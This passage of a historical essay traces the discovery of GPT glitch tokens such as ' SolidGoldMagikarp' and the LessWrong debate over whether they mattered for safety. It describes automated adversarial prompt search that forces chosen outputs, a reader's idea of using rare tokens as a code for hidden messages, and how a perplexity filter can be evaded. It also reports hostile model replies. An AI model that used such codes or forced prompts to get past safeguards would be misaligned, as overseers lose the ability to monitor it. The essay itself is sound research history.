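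He counted these coherent answers as evidence against his own explanation, and suggested that GPT-3 was large enough to learn about obscure tokens that GPT-2 had not learned. A simpler possibility is that his test could not have exposed the problem, because he had asked for a continuation, and a model can learn what usually follows a token without learning how to spell it. Asking GPT-3 to repeat the string would have tested the spelling. The answers do suggest that these two tokens appeared in GPT-3's training data, though probably rarely.

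Scherlis wrote the document at a safety organisation and published it on a site for alignment research, but he treated the tokens as a puzzle about what GPT-2 had learned and didn't discuss misuse, unreliable output or any other risk.

### A bot's name in a text generator

Another early sighting is harder to date. The maker of TPPStreamerBot, the program behind the glitch token "StreamerBot", described it in a comment under the first post. The bot served fans of Twitch Plays Pokémon, an online stream in which viewers jointly controlled a Pokémon game by typing chat commands. It copied the streamer's chat messages to a live update page on Reddit.

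The maker had earlier typed a username from the art site DeviantArt into TalkToTransformer, a website that used GPT-2 to continue users' text. The continuation included the bot's name and text formatted like the bot's updates. The maker found this bizarre because the username had no connection with the bot.

It may have been a coincidence, since an unfamiliar username is a reasonable cue for text from a site full of usernames. The format of the updates is more informative, because GPT-2 could hardly have reproduced it without seeing some of the bot's posts in training. This string was therefore probably in the training text too. GPT-2 also produced the name without being asked, which is the reverse of later sightings such as davinci-instruct-beta's failure to produce "StreamerBot" on request. The maker wrote the story down only after the first post had made the token famous, so it is weak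 evidence of what anyone understood at the time.

### The week before the first post

The earliest datable public report of the failure itself is a tweet that janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies language models, posted on 29 January 2023 at about 04:45 UTC, when it was still the evening of 28 January in the United States. The time can be calculated from the tweet's ID, 1619557173352370186, because Twitter IDs include a count of milliseconds since a moment on 4 November 2010. Dividing the ID by 2²² and dropping the remainder gives that count, 386,132,520,044.

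Scherlis saw the tweet and wrote a short note on LessWrong about "something fun" he had just found out: ChatGPT treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and could not tell that the user had typed anything else. His favourite demonstration was to ask ChatGPT whether the writer G. K. Chesterton had wanted to SolidGoldMagikarp the wealth of industrial civilization. Chesterton argued for spreading property widely, so the question makes sense if the token means "distribute". For a more rigorous test, he recommended asking ChatGPT to repeat a few random words and then adding the token.

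He also gave the accepted cause, that the string had its own token but almost never appeared in ChatGPT's training text, and called the result a "blind spot". He was wrong to write that the string had appeared only "a few times" in the tokenizer's training text, because a string that rare would not get a token. A reader objected that he didn't see how a string could be common enough to get a token but so rare that the model mistook it for another word. The objection holds only if the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same text.

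The same reader wondered whether the model was confusing two entries that shared a storage slot, as can happen in some computer programs. Scherlis answered that something similar but less clear-cut was likely. The embedding space has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so some embeddings must overlap. Training normally keeps them far enough apart, but does little to separate a very rare token from its neighbours. He bet that "distribute" had the closest embedding to " SolidGoldMagikarp". The model might then output "distribute" because that token's embedding was longer, as in his experiment with the stripped model, or because it had learned to produce "distribute" for any embedding in that neighbourhood. He added that ChatGPT had once or twice answered "disperse" instead.

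In the same reply, Scherlis linked the note to his 2021 document. He said he had looked briefly in that document at a similar phenomenon with other rare tokens, but hadn't checked how models behaved on them, which was "probably worth doing". Rumbelow and Watkins had already been checking this for some time but had not yet published anything.

The note makes no safety claim, but one of the replies does. A reader who had confirmed the effect called it a good illustration that "we have no idea what we're doing with deep learning", since nobody had predicted it. He also described a possible attack in which someone collects rare tokens, finds out how a model interprets each one, and uses them as a code for hidden messages. He proposed asking the model to define every token in its vocabulary, then sorting the answers by how much their spelling differed from the original. Rumbelow and Watkins's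 catalogue, based on a similar sweep, would have answered much of his question, so he probably wrote before they published it. If so, at least one person had seen the tokens as a sign of danger before the first post, although he gave the idea only a few lines.

A lighter Twitter thread from the same days began with a question about people's favourite language model tokens. Someone chose " SolidGoldMagikarp", noting that it had remained a single token since GPT-2, and credited an account called nabla_theta. Getting GPT-3 to repeat the token was called a "fun exercise".

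In the next message, the writer reported using the models' answers to weird tokens as fingerprints, to match models trained to follow instructions with the base models behind them. This was useful because OpenAI sold access to several models without always disclosing which ones it had developed from which. An archived copy of the thread dates the message to 2 February at 00:57 UTC. The messages above it are older, but the copy doesn't show by how much. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* index page lists a full post on the method by janus, dated 9 February.

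Nobody in the archived thread treated the tokens as a safety problem. The writer did not point out that fingerprinting could help outsiders check what a company has released. In the last message, someone asked how similar the embeddings of " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "distribute" are. Measuring this would have tested Scherlis's bet.

### Who learned of the tokens from whom?

In *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, a post of 14 February 2023 about where the strings came from, Rumbelow and Watkins say they found the set of tokens in mid-January, about two weeks before janus's tweet. This fits the other dates they gave, including those of ChatGPT's changing answers to " Smartstocks". All of this evidence is their own testimony from February, but there is no obvious reason to doubt it. They did not publish their first post until about a week after the tweet.

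They appear to have found the tokens without Scherlis's document. A reader linked to it under the first post as a "previous related exploration" and quoted the wastebasket passage. In their post of 14 February, after that comment, they were still working on questions he had answered. They could not find the string "assetsadobe" anywhere online and wondered whether it came from a hack. They attributed "natureconservancy" to the Nature Conservancy of Canada, a separate charity from the American one, because its web address and social media accounts use that name. The image address that GPT-3 had given Scherlis contains both strings in its domain name, so the image server at that address probably accounts for both tokens.

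Puzzle & Dragons is a similar case. Scherlis identified the game in 2021 by giving GPT-2 the Chinese or Japanese names of its dragons. Rumbelow and Watkins identified it again in February 2023 by investigating " Leilan", one of its characters. This suggests that they either hadn't read his document closely or hadn't connected it with their own list.

Scherlis's case is the best documented. According to an edit at the top of his note, he first saw the effect in janus's tweet. His explanation of the cause appears to have been his own, and he had already proposed it for other tokens in 2021.

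How janus learned of the effect is less clear. The tweet could have drawn on Rumbelow and Watkins's unpublished work, since they had known about the tokens for around two weeks. Both parties also featured the same token out of well over a hundred weird ones, which is weak evidence of a connection. But " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a name that anyone scrolling through the vocabulary might notice, and the credit to nabla_theta suggests that it was already known as a curiosity. Someone who knew of it could have found the failure just by asking ChatGPT to repeat it. Neither Scherlis's note nor the archived thread mentions Rumbelow and Watkins, so these sources cannot settle whether janus found the failure independently or heard about it from the pair.

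## Who called it a safety matter, when, and on what grounds?

Rumbelow and Watkins published their first post at 22:02 UTC on 5 February 2023. They called the tokens a "previously undocumented failure mode" and described their search method as a source of "adversarial prompts". They came closest to a point about alignment when they wrote that some answers were "explicitly contrary to the purpose of the model". OpenAI had trained davinci-instruct-beta to follow instructions, but it answered a very simple one with an insult. Rumbelow and Watkins drew no conclusion from this about the risks of AI. MATS lists the post as research by its fellows, and its summary also mentions only the failure mode and the varying answers at temperature 0.

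Readers made the safety argument, and they made it mostly in comments. The posts that linked to the discovery over the next twelve days were largely about other things:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February, 22:02 | First post |
| 6 February, 19:09 | Second post, with measurements |
| 6 February, 23:28 | Kory Mathewson of the AI company DeepMind tweets a joke prompt in which "uyomi" appears, later added to the list of weird tokens |
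| 9 February, 01:30 | janus's post on tracing OpenAI's models |
| 11 February, 18:27 | A post about a single neuron in GPT-2 |
| 13 February, 18:52 | A post explaining token embeddings |
| 14 February, 10:17 | Third post, on where the strings came from |
| 14 February, 14:54 | The test that ranked tokens in random directions |
| 14 February | Notice on the first post that ChatGPT appears to have a patch |
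| 17 February, 02:06 | A comment about Microsoft's Bing Chat links to the first post |

(The time of Mathewson's tweet is calculated from its ID, as for janus's.) Up to 14 February, these posts deal with how the models work, how OpenAI made them or where the strings came from. The claim that the tokens mattered for safety came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made it in the discussion under the first post within days of its publication.

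### Praise for breaking things

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He first wrote only that he strongly approved of the work, and later explained why. He argued, roughly, that people who build a system tend to imagine it working well and so overlook ways it can fail. Making AI safe therefore takes people with a security mindset, the computer security term for the habit of asking how one could make a system misbehave. In his view, Rumbelow and Watkins had gone beyond clever prompting by using technical tools to find an anomaly inside the model, matching it to strange outward behaviour, and following up the implications. He concluded that the field should cherish people who find "interesting new kinds of AI breakages", and should rank doing so above a fair number of its other priorities.

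Yudkowsky's argument is about researchers. He thought the anomalies were "maybe exploitable", but he didn't describe an attack or predict any harm from the tokens, and his conclusion would hold even if OpenAI removed them all the next day. It depends on whether people who are good at finding odd, harmless faults will also be good at finding dangerous ones, and one post is weak evidence for that. He said he had not done due diligence on the work or its authors, or compared it with the best work elsewhere. On that limited reading, he saw "at least the outer ring" of a security mindset in their work.

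His description fits the two researchers' later sweep of the whole vocabulary better than the discovery itself, which was an accident.

Another reader wanted to take this further, and compared the work so far to writing tests for a program by hand. Software engineers also use fuzzing, in which a computer generates large numbers of unusual inputs and records which ones make the program fail. Many fuzzers keep an input if it makes the program run lines of code that no earlier input had reached. The reader noted that this doesn't carry over easily to neural networks. A GPT model performs essentially the same sequence of operations whatever the text, so there are no unvisited lines to aim for. Testing every prompt isn't feasible either, because 50,257 tokens form about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and most prompts are much longer than two tokens.

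LessWrong then curated the post, which means the site promoted it to its readers, and the curation notice gave Yudkowsky's view a wider audience. The notice's writer called the post "very cool" and said that a weekly supply of findings like it would make the future feel quite different. To explain what was good about the post, the writer quoted Yudkowsky's comment at length and added no separate argument.

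### Prompts that force an answer

One commenter made a more concrete safety case about the half of the post that did not concern glitch tokens, which covered a method for generating prompts. The commenter found the tokens "cool" but was more interested in this method. Redwood Research had a language model that was meant to avoid violence, and the commenter expected the method to make it easy to find prompts that would produce violent text anyway. On this argument, an automated search can find inputs that make a model do what it was trained not to do, even when ordinary testing suggests that the training worked.

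Another reader tried a version of this on a paragraph about COVID, letting the search change only a fraction of the tokens to see how many changes it needed to make the model reliably produce a chosen output. A few were enough. The reader gave no success rates, so we don't know how often the method works, but it is closer to a usable attack than anything involving " SolidGoldMagikarp".

A possible defence also came up in the comments. A language model can estimate how probable a piece of text is, which an ordinary image classifier cannot do for a picture. A company could therefore reject prompts that its own model finds very improbable. The usual measure is the average surprise per token, where n is the number of tokens:

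S = −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

A glitch token should be easy to catch this way, because training pushes its probability towards zero. The altered paragraph is harder to catch. Suppose a normal paragraph has 100 tokens with an average surprise of 3, and an attacker replaces three tokens with words that each have a surprise of 12. The average rises only to (97 × 3 + 3 × 12) / 100 = 3.27, well within the range of ordinary writing. A filter that checked each token separately would catch the three words, but it would also reject many typos and unusual names.

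The commenter who mentioned Redwood argued that anyone trying to stop a deployed model from saying offensive things should start with prompts that users might realistically type, "rather than crazy edge cases like 'StreamerBot'". Hardly anyone would have typed that string into ChatGPT by chance, so the tokens were an unlikely source of everyday harm, although an attacker could enter them deliberately.

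The same commenter asked how the method might help with "eliciting latent knowledge", a recognised problem in alignment research. The problem is how to get a model to report what it has internally represented as true, even when its training rewards a different answer. Rumbelow and Watkins had written only "eliciting knowledge", a far more modest aim. The commenter was putting their work into the vocabulary of alignment.

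### Tracing a model to its origins

Three days and three and a half hours after the first post, janus published *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*. The post developed an idea from the Twitter thread a week earlier: using glitch tokens as fingerprints to identify the base model behind each instruct model, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Models have learned almost nothing about a glitch token, so each responds to it differently. Ordinary questions don't help much, since any two capable models will repeat the word "table" when asked.

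The next-token probabilities for " SolidGoldMagikarp" show why this works: the base model code-davinci-002 gave "dis" 32 per cent, and older base models far less than 1 per cent. Suppose that an observer thinks a new model is equally likely to come from either source, and the model begins its answer with "dis". The ratio of the two probabilities is the weight of the evidence:

p("dis" | code-davinci-002) / p("dis" | older base) > 0.32 / 0.01 = 32

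The odds in favour of code-davinci-002 go from even to more than 32 to 1. A word that both models copy perfectly would leave the odds even, because it wouldn't help the observer tell the models apart.

This calculation is too simple because it treats the new model as an unchanged copy of its base. Instruction training made "dis" almost certain in text-davinci-002, and other training might have removed the quirk. A match is therefore good evidence of common descent, but a mismatch is only weak evidence against it.

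One reader accidentally found the same kind of clue when the you.com search engine's chatbot also treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". The reader was surprised that two seemingly unrelated systems shared something so obscure, and suggested that they might have the same vocabulary or that you.com might have built its chatbot on ChatGPT. A shared vocabulary would not be enough to explain the match, because older GPT-3 models had the same vocabulary and did not favour that word. It is more likely that the you.com chatbot used an OpenAI model.

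How far this counts as a safety matter depends on how people use it. Researchers studying how instruction training changes a model need to compare it with the right base model, or they will mistake differences between two base models for effects of the training. The method also gives outsiders some means of checking what a company has released. In both cases the tokens are a tool for investigating models, and it hardly matters that they are faults.

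### Insults, trauma and Bing Chat

Some readers were more struck by the tone of the answers. One thought that models that evade, insult and cite security concerns resembled people who have been through abuse, and blamed training on human feedback. On this reading, the training that is supposed to make models well behaved would be doing damage. One of the two researchers replied, on or after 7 February, that it had been hard not to treat the phenomenon as "an object of psychological study", with some tokens "triggering" GPT-3.

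Instruction training can't account for the failure itself, because GPT-J and the GPT-2 models failed without it. It might still affect the tone. Rumbelow and Watkins quoted janus's observation that the instruct models were "particularly deranged", but nobody had compared how often models with and without instruction training gave hostile replies.

The person behind " gmaxwell" also joined the discussion, calling himself "one of the GPT3 basilisks" (in forum slang, a basilisk is something that harms whoever encounters it). He and Peter Todd had both worked on Bitcoin and been harassed on Reddit. He guessed that an early model had started repeating defamatory claims about them, and that someone at OpenAI had then filtered out text that mentioned them. If he was right, a precaution against defamation would have caused the glitch. As far as he knew, he had never complained to OpenAI about its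 models. Usernames from the counting forum produce the same effect, so his guess isn't needed to explain it.

By the middle of the month, much of the forum's attention had moved to Bing Chat, Microsoft's new chatbot, which had threatened some of its users. The comment of 17 February appeared under a post called *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* and has received 329 points, more than twice as many as janus's post. The link brought the tokens into a dispute about a product that people were using. In both cases a system meant to be helpful had become hostile to its user, but this obvious resemblance doesn't establish a common cause. Glitch tokens work only if someone enters one of a small set of strings that the model never learned to read, whereas Bing Chat became hostile in conversations made of ordinary words.

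The tokens could have been more useful here for identifying which model a product was running. A reader reported under the first post that the model in Bing "knows about SolidGoldMagikarp", unlike ChatGPT. If it could repeat the string unaided, this would suggest a different model or vocabulary. But Bing Chat could search the web, where the string had become easy to find, so recognising it isn't enough to show either difference.

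### "I don't understand the fuss"

Some readers were less impressed. The one who attributed the finding to hubness suspected that the cause was uninteresting and perhaps already well understood. He added that if hubness was the explanation, the effect was not specific to GPT models or even to language models. Another pointed out that academic researchers studying "universal adversarial triggers" had already searched for worst-case prompts in 2019 and used them to analyse GPT-2. This weakened the authors' claim that their prompt method was new.

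These objections weaken the claim that the discovery was a breakthrough more than they weaken its relevance to safety. Engineers understood many security flaws long before they stopped shipping them. Hubness also doesn't explain why models fail on the tokens, and those failures caused the fuss. Still, the dissenters had a fair point against anyone who treated the strange answers as a sign of something deep, since a dull cause can produce very strange text.

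Others liked the post but were puzzled by its success. One asked why it was the tenth-highest-scoring post in the site's history, even after correcting for the inflation of scores over time. Another suspected that many voters hadn't read Yudkowsky's comment, which this reader took to mean that civilisation ought to do a lot of this sort of work, not that the work was especially impressive.

The later vote totals are about 675 points for the first post, 114 for the second, which has most of the measurements, and 92 for the third. This suggests that readers were not voting mainly for technical detail, though some of the gap is normal because fewer people read sequels. Votes don't show why people voted, so a high score is not evidence that readers saw a risk, and many may simply have enjoyed the post.

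### Should they have kept it quiet?

One reader accepted that the tokens mattered for safety but asked whether it wouldn't be better to keep such findings private rather than publish them, at least until OpenAI claimed that its model was reliable or safe.

Computer security researchers usually tell the company about a fault before they tell the public, so that it has time to repair the fault. This reader wanted to keep the fault from the company too. If researchers publish a fault early, the company repairs it and can later present a clean product. But if they wait until the company, a regulator or public opinion has declared the model trustworthy, the fault refutes that claim.

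Researchers could use a secret list of glitch tokens to check how widely a company has fixed the problem. Suppose they find 100 glitch tokens and tell no one. The company later says it has fixed the problem, and the researchers find that 90 of their 100 now work. If their list is a fair sample, the company has fixed about 90 per cent of all such tokens, including those the researchers never found. If the list were public, the company could fix only those 100, and the researchers would learn nothing about the rest by testing them.

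The respondent replied that publishing ways to break a model is "much more alignment than capabilities". Many people in the field hesitate to publish work that makes AI systems more capable, because it could lead to dangerous ones sooner. In this case OpenAI had already released the capabilities, so the respondent saw no reason not to publish the weaknesses as well. The first reader stood by the argument about timing but marked it "unconfident" and acknowledged counterarguments.

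Secrecy had little chance of working for these tokens. The vocabulary was public, janus's tweet had been up for a week, and anyone with access to the models could repeat the search. Secrecy would also have prevented others from checking the result. The proposal makes more sense for a fault that is hard to rediscover, but it would then have a serious drawback, because users would keep relying on a system that somebody knew to be faulty.

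By 14 February, nine days after the first post, ChatGPT had changed. Rumbelow and Watkins added a notice that OpenAI appeared to have patched it, but that the models in OpenAI's playground, its website for experimenting with them, could still behave very strangely, particularly davinci-instruct. They cited no explanation from OpenAI. The timing doesn't prove that the company was responding to them, since ChatGPT's answers to " Smartstocks" had already changed twice before they published.

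If OpenAI did act on the post, both sides of the dispute could claim some support. The advocate of secrecy had feared a quick repair to the best-known product. But the older models still failed, so anyone could still show that the fault had existed.

### How long did it take?

Yudkowsky's comment is the first prominent safety reading, but a reply to Scherlis's note that described rare tokens as a possible code for hidden messages may be older. A comment in Scherlis's thread links to the first post but is dated 4 February at 22:58 UTC, 23 hours before that post, so its writer probably added the link in a later edit. The thread was therefore already running the day before publication. The two candidates are only days apart, so which came first makes little difference to the longer intervals below.

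| Counting from | What people could know at that point | Lag to the first safety reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2's vocabulary | The strings, but not the failures | About four years |
| December 2021: Scherlis finds the cluster in GPT-2 | The odd embeddings and their likely cause | About 14 months |
| Mid-January 2023: the two researchers find the tokens | The failures, in unpublished work | About three weeks |
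| 29 January 2023: janus's tweet | One failure, in public | About a week |
| 5 February 2023: the first post | The catalogue of tokens and answers | Days at most; none if the reply to Scherlis came first |

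## Why did the safety reading come so quickly?

Scherlis described the odd embeddings in a 2021 document, which drew no known safety reading. By early February 2023 he had also described ChatGPT's failure and its cause in a note, which drew one short reply. The first post drew several within days. Its authors worked in an alignment research programme and published where people look for signs of danger from AI. Anyone could check the fault on ChatGPT in a minute, some of the answers were hostile or eerie, and the authors called the effect a failure mode. Any of these could have sped up the reaction, but the earlier sightings suggest that several of them were not enough on their own.

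### A programme for alignment researchers

SERI MATS paired promising applicants with established mentors for eight weeks to increase the number of alignment researchers. In June 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, granted it $316,000. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explained in *April 2023*, a report on the Fund's grants, that junior researchers had very few other ways to try alignment work when the programme began. They did not say who paid for the programme in the winter of 2022–23, when Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens, so it is unclear whether the grant funded that work.

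Working among alignment researchers evidently didn't lead people to see these tokens as a danger. Rumbelow and Watkins left the safety argument to their readers, although people in a programme like theirs have good reason to look for risks and Rumbelow has another post on the forum about misaligned systems. Scherlis worked at a safety organisation in 2021 and reported only a pattern in GPT-2's weights. Janus had ties to the programme at least by April 2023, when the Fund paid for a researcher to continue in SERI MATS with janus as a mentor. But janus's post of 9 February used the tokens to trace models and did not warn about them.

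In March 2023 the Fund approved $195,000 for Leap Laboratories, Rumbelow's new organisation for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The fund manager who assessed the application was excited "primarily" by the strength of her work with Watkins on the tokens, and added that findings of this kind are easy to verify and replicate. Like Yudkowsky's, his judgement was about the researchers and didn't depend on the tokens being dangerous. The Fund had also become more selective, and under its new standard it would have turned down 28 per cent of its grants from earlier in 2022.

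The decision came at least three weeks after the first post, so it can't have caused the first reactions. Hoping for such support might have influenced how the authors presented their work, but it is a poor explanation of what their readers wrote.

### The same finding before other readers

People who came across the same discovery elsewhere often took it differently. In *solidgoldmagikarp and other words that cause buggy behavior with chatgpt*, a thread on the general discussion site Tildes, one user repeated the experiment and got "distribute" and "406s". Another complained about the engineering, saying that such strings come from building a tokenizer's vocabulary automatically, whereas developers of older language software had chosen entries that made sense. Futurism's news article *Forbidden Phrases* presented the strings as words that "inexplicably" break ChatGPT. Its reporters tried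 " SolidGoldMagikarp" and got "disperse".

Even people close to LessWrong could share the finding without alarm. Scott Alexander, whose newsletter Astral Codex Ten shares many readers with the forum, listed it as number 22 in his February links. His entry described the tokens' position in the embedding space and the "distribute" answer, but didn't include a warning or mention the model's insults. *ChatGPT goes wild! Is “SolidGoldMagikarp” the new “42”?* (2023), a blog post from 9 February, quoted the entry and treated the finding as a mystery for an amateur detective.

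These contrasts suggest that the audience mattered, though not necessarily because LessWrong's readers were unusually perceptive. A large audience can produce a fast safety reading by chance. If each reader has a probability p of making the safety argument, the probability that at least one of N readers makes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of seeing a danger, the probability that at least one does is 18 per cent with 20 readers and 95 per cent with 300. The first safety reading comes when the quickest reader sees a danger, though the typical reader may see none. Scherlis put his 2023 note in LessWrong's shortform, a space for brief remarks that usually attracts fewer readers than full posts. This might explain much of the difference between the two reactions.

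The audience had probably grown since 2021 too. The Fund received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of that year, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Not all were about AI, but the increase suggests many more people were looking for work on such risks.

These readers could also connect a new finding to established problems. One was eliciting latent knowledge, which a commenter raised under the first post. In 2022 the Fund paid for a gathering of the winners of a contest on this problem, and in March 2023 it granted $167,480 to a team that had begun related work in SERI MATS. A reader on Tildes was unlikely to have this problem in mind.

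### Easy to test, but mostly mild

Checking Scherlis's 2021 findings meant loading GPT-2's weights and plotting them. By February 2023, a reader could test a glitch token by typing one sentence into ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released only at the end of November, so many people were still discovering what it could do. But the token was easy to misspell. One reader asked ChatGPT what would have happened if Paul Revere had shouted "two if by SolidGoldMagiKarp". Because of the capital K, the model never received the glitch token, and it answered sensibly that this would have added fantasy or humour.

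The test was easy to run, which must have helped the thread grow, but that alone can't explain the safety reading. Scherlis had invited people to try the same test for fun in *Adam Scherlis's Shortform*, and the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) also presented it as entertainment.

The hostile answers came mostly from davinci-instruct-beta, which was available only through OpenAI's playground or API. One reader reproduced the substitutions and the stalling but could not get the insults, the religious text or the ominous remarks. Anyone who tried only ChatGPT would probably have seen just the milder responses. The ease of testing and the hostility therefore reinforced each other less than it might seem, because most people could quickly confirm that something was wrong but had to take the strangest examples on trust.

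Those examples held people's attention. Readers joked that Rumbelow and Watkins might be characters in an SCP story, a kind of online horror fiction written as scientific reports about dangerous objects. Watkins kept working on " petertodd" long after the first posts. In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* he recalled that the token had been only "marginally more interesting" than most glitch tokens until he happened to try a new kind of prompt on it. That kind of prompt produced nothing noteworthy with the other glitch tokens. He described the later " petertodd" completions as increasingly puzzling and troubling.

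But only one of the main safety arguments under the first post, the comparison between retrained models and abused people, relied on the hostile tone of the model's answers. The tone may also have influenced people who didn't mention it, but it explains the post's popularity better than it explains the reasons people gave for taking the post seriously.

### What the first post added

Scherlis's note featured one glitch token, while the first post featured more than a hundred, with a far wider range of answers. So many failures suggest that OpenAI had not checked whether its models could handle their own vocabulary, whereas one swapped word is easy to dismiss as a quirk.

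The post also left more unexplained than Scherlis's note, which gave the cause along with the effect. Rumbelow and Watkins offered only "a possible, partial explanation" and admitted that they had no good argument for why untrained tokens should gather near the centroid. An unexplained effect leaves more room for alarming guesses. Still, a known cause did not reassure everyone, since the reader who answered the note with a safety argument had Scherlis's explanation available.

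The wording may also have helped. Rumbelow and Watkins used the phrase "failure mode", an engineering term for a way a system can break, which invites readers to ask how else it could break. But Scherlis's "blind spot" and the "buggy behavior" in the Tildes thread's title also describe defects, so calling the effect a fault was evidently not enough to prompt a safety reading.

Rumbelow and Watkins linked the inside of the models to their behaviour in one post, whereas Scherlis had covered the two in separate texts. Of the post's additions, this link has the most direct support as a reason for the quick safety reading. Yudkowsky, whose safety reading was the most prominent, said that he valued the link, which is at least some evidence that it influenced him. There is no comparable testimony for the number of tokens or the phrase "failure mode".

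The cases differ in several respects at once:

| Account | Main readers | Testable on ChatGPT | Hostile answers | How the account described the effect | Safety reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherlis's 2021 document | Alignment researchers | No | No | A "wastebasket" | None known |
| Twitter thread, by 2 February 2023 | Twitter users | Yes | No | A "fun exercise" | None in the archived messages |
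| Scherlis's 2023 note | LessWrong readers | Yes | No | A "blind spot" | One short reply |
| First post | LessWrong readers | Yes | Yes | A "failure mode" | Several within days |
| Tildes thread on the first post | General readers | Yes | Yes, in the post under discussion | "Buggy behavior" | One user blamed the tokenizer |

The table has only five cases, but five causes that can each be present or absent make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Scherlis's note and the first post had the same kind of reader and concerned the same fault in the same product. They differed in the number of tokens, the range and tone of the answers, the explanation, the wording, the length and probably the size of the audience, so comparing them can't establish which difference mattered. The Tildes thread is a better test of whether the kind of reader mattered, but it was on a different site, and nobody knows how many people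 there saw a danger and didn't write about it.

Scherlis's note is also a poor test of whether alarm would follow eventually, because it came after janus's tweet of 29 January and had a week at most before the first post took over the discussion. Given a few more days, someone might have made a fuller safety argument under it. His 2021 document is a better test, because it had been public for months without causing any alarm. But it described only a pattern in the weights, so its readers had no failure to be alarmed about.

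Bing Chat came too late to explain the first reactions. Microsoft unveiled it on 7 February, two days after the first post, and its threatening messages to users became widely known only around the middle of the month. Yudkowsky had made his argument within days of the post. News about Bing Chat may have helped sustain interest in the tokens, since Watkins, in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, put the peak of that interest at around 14 February. It could also have added to the first post's final score, which includes votes cast long afterwards.

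### A low threshold for alarm

A less flattering explanation is that a community that expects AI to be dangerous will treat almost any oddity in an AI system as a safety matter. On this view, the safety reading came quickly because the community had a low threshold for concern, not because it had insight. Such a community will report real problems early, but it will also report many harmless oddities.

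Suppose one in ten reported oddities matters for safety, and a forum reads 90 per cent of those as safety problems. If it also reads 80 per cent of the harmless ones that way, a safety reading raises the probability that an oddity matters from 10 per cent to only 11 per cent. If it reads 10 per cent of the harmless ones that way, the probability rises to 50 per cent. The forum catches most of the important oddities in both cases and may respond equally fast, so we can judge how informative its safety readings are only by checking how often it gives them to harmless oddities.

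The thread contains some support for this explanation. Yudkowsky expressed strong approval before giving his reasons, and without checking the work carefully. The reader who defended publication sorted the finding into one of two categories, "alignment" or "capabilities". If those are the only categories, studying almost any fault will count as alignment work unless the fault makes a model more capable. Readers also gave very different reasons for thinking the post mattered. They may have reached that conclusion before looking for reasons, but a finding with several implications would produce the same variety.

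Other evidence suggests that an oddity alone was not enough to raise safety concerns. Scherlis's document had appeared on a site devoted to alignment without anyone raising an alarm, Alexander passed the tokens on as a curiosity, and some commenters on the first post saw no cause for concern. More plausibly, the forum ignored odd internal patterns but reacted readily once a model visibly misbehaved.

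A low threshold for raising an alarm can also be reasonable. If a false alarm does harm F and a missed danger does harm M, raising an alarm is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is greater than F / (F + M). When missing a danger is 99 times as harmful, that probability is only 1 per cent. A forum comment takes little effort to write or ignore, so quick, speculative safety readings may be worth having even if most are wrong. But with such a low threshold, a quick reading is not evidence that its writer understood the fault better than others did.

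Looking at how the forum reacted to other oddities could help show whether it had insight or was just quick to call anything odd a safety problem. Someone would collect every post from a fixed period that reported odd behaviour in a language model, including the forgotten ones, and record whether a reader made a safety argument and how soon. Judges who had not seen the comments would then decide which oddities had later led to an attack, a failure in use or a change in how developers test models. If the forum had insight, its readers should have made safety arguments sooner and more often about those oddities than about the rest, whereas a tendency to see safety problems everywhere would produce little difference.

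An experiment could separate the causes that are mixed together in the record. Researchers could show readers the same fault but vary the number of tokens (one or a hundred), the tone of the answers (mild or hostile), whether the cause is explained, and whether the fault is called a "curiosity" or a "failure mode". The low-threshold explanation would gain support if insulting answers or the words "failure mode" made readers much more likely to see a danger, while information about how an attacker could use the fault made little difference. People who had already heard of " SolidGoldMagikarp", including much of LessWrong, would have to be excluded from the experiment.

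## How well did the open forum investigate it?

The first post drew more than 200 comments, according to LessWrong's index page. Commenters who had no part in the original work ran small experiments and tried to reproduce the results. They were very good at tracing where the strings came from and quick to correct factual errors, but they rarely measured how often an effect occurred. Watkins spent much of the following months on the output of a single token.

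### Where the names came from

Rumbelow and Watkins had learned little from searching for the strings on Google. A reader found five of them, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", in a GitHub repository with the code for a bot that updated the "Hall of Counters", a leaderboard for Reddit's counting forum, r/counting. The reader tried another name from the leaderboard, davidjl123, and ChatGPT broke off or misread that too.

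One reader thought the usernames had entered OpenAI's data through GitHub. Others pointed to Reddit, where these users had each posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments containing only a number, which fits the accepted cause. Willison (2023) reported in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 turned the name into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". GPT-4 has a different vocabulary, so the name was probably also frequent in the text used to build it.

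Some of the people behind the token names wrote in. The maker of TPPStreamerBot explained what the bot did and said the Redditor SolidGoldMagikarp had belonged to the same Twitch Plays Pokémon community. Greg Maxwell confirmed that " gmaxwell" was his username, which made it more likely that " petertodd" referred to his friend the Bitcoin developer and not a Canadian academic of the same name.

Maxwell was a good authority on whose name it was, but not on what OpenAI had done with it, and other readers disputed his guess that OpenAI had filtered out text about the two men. A colleague of the authors had also concluded from GPT's answers that it had been trained on Todd's website, which would be surprising if OpenAI had removed everything that mentioned him.

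On 14 February, nine days after the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins collected the known origins in *SolidGoldMagikarp III*. They worked from a list of 140 tokens and could place most of the recognisable names:

| Origin | Examples | Basis for the identification |
|---|---|---|
| r/counting | " SolidGoldMagikarp", " Smartstocks", " davidjl" | The leaderboard |
| Kerbal Space Program, a spaceflight game (ten tokens) | " guiIcon", " externalToEVAOnly" | Game files, and a reader who recognised properties used by the game's mods |
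| An online shop | "catentry", "quickShip", "inventoryQuantity" | The source code of a page selling a dress |
| Minecraft | "ForgeModLoader", "MpServer" | Log files |
| Rocket League, a car football game | "PsyNetMessage" | Log files |
| Puzzle & Dragons | " Leilan", " Mechdragon", " Dragonbound" | The game's websites |

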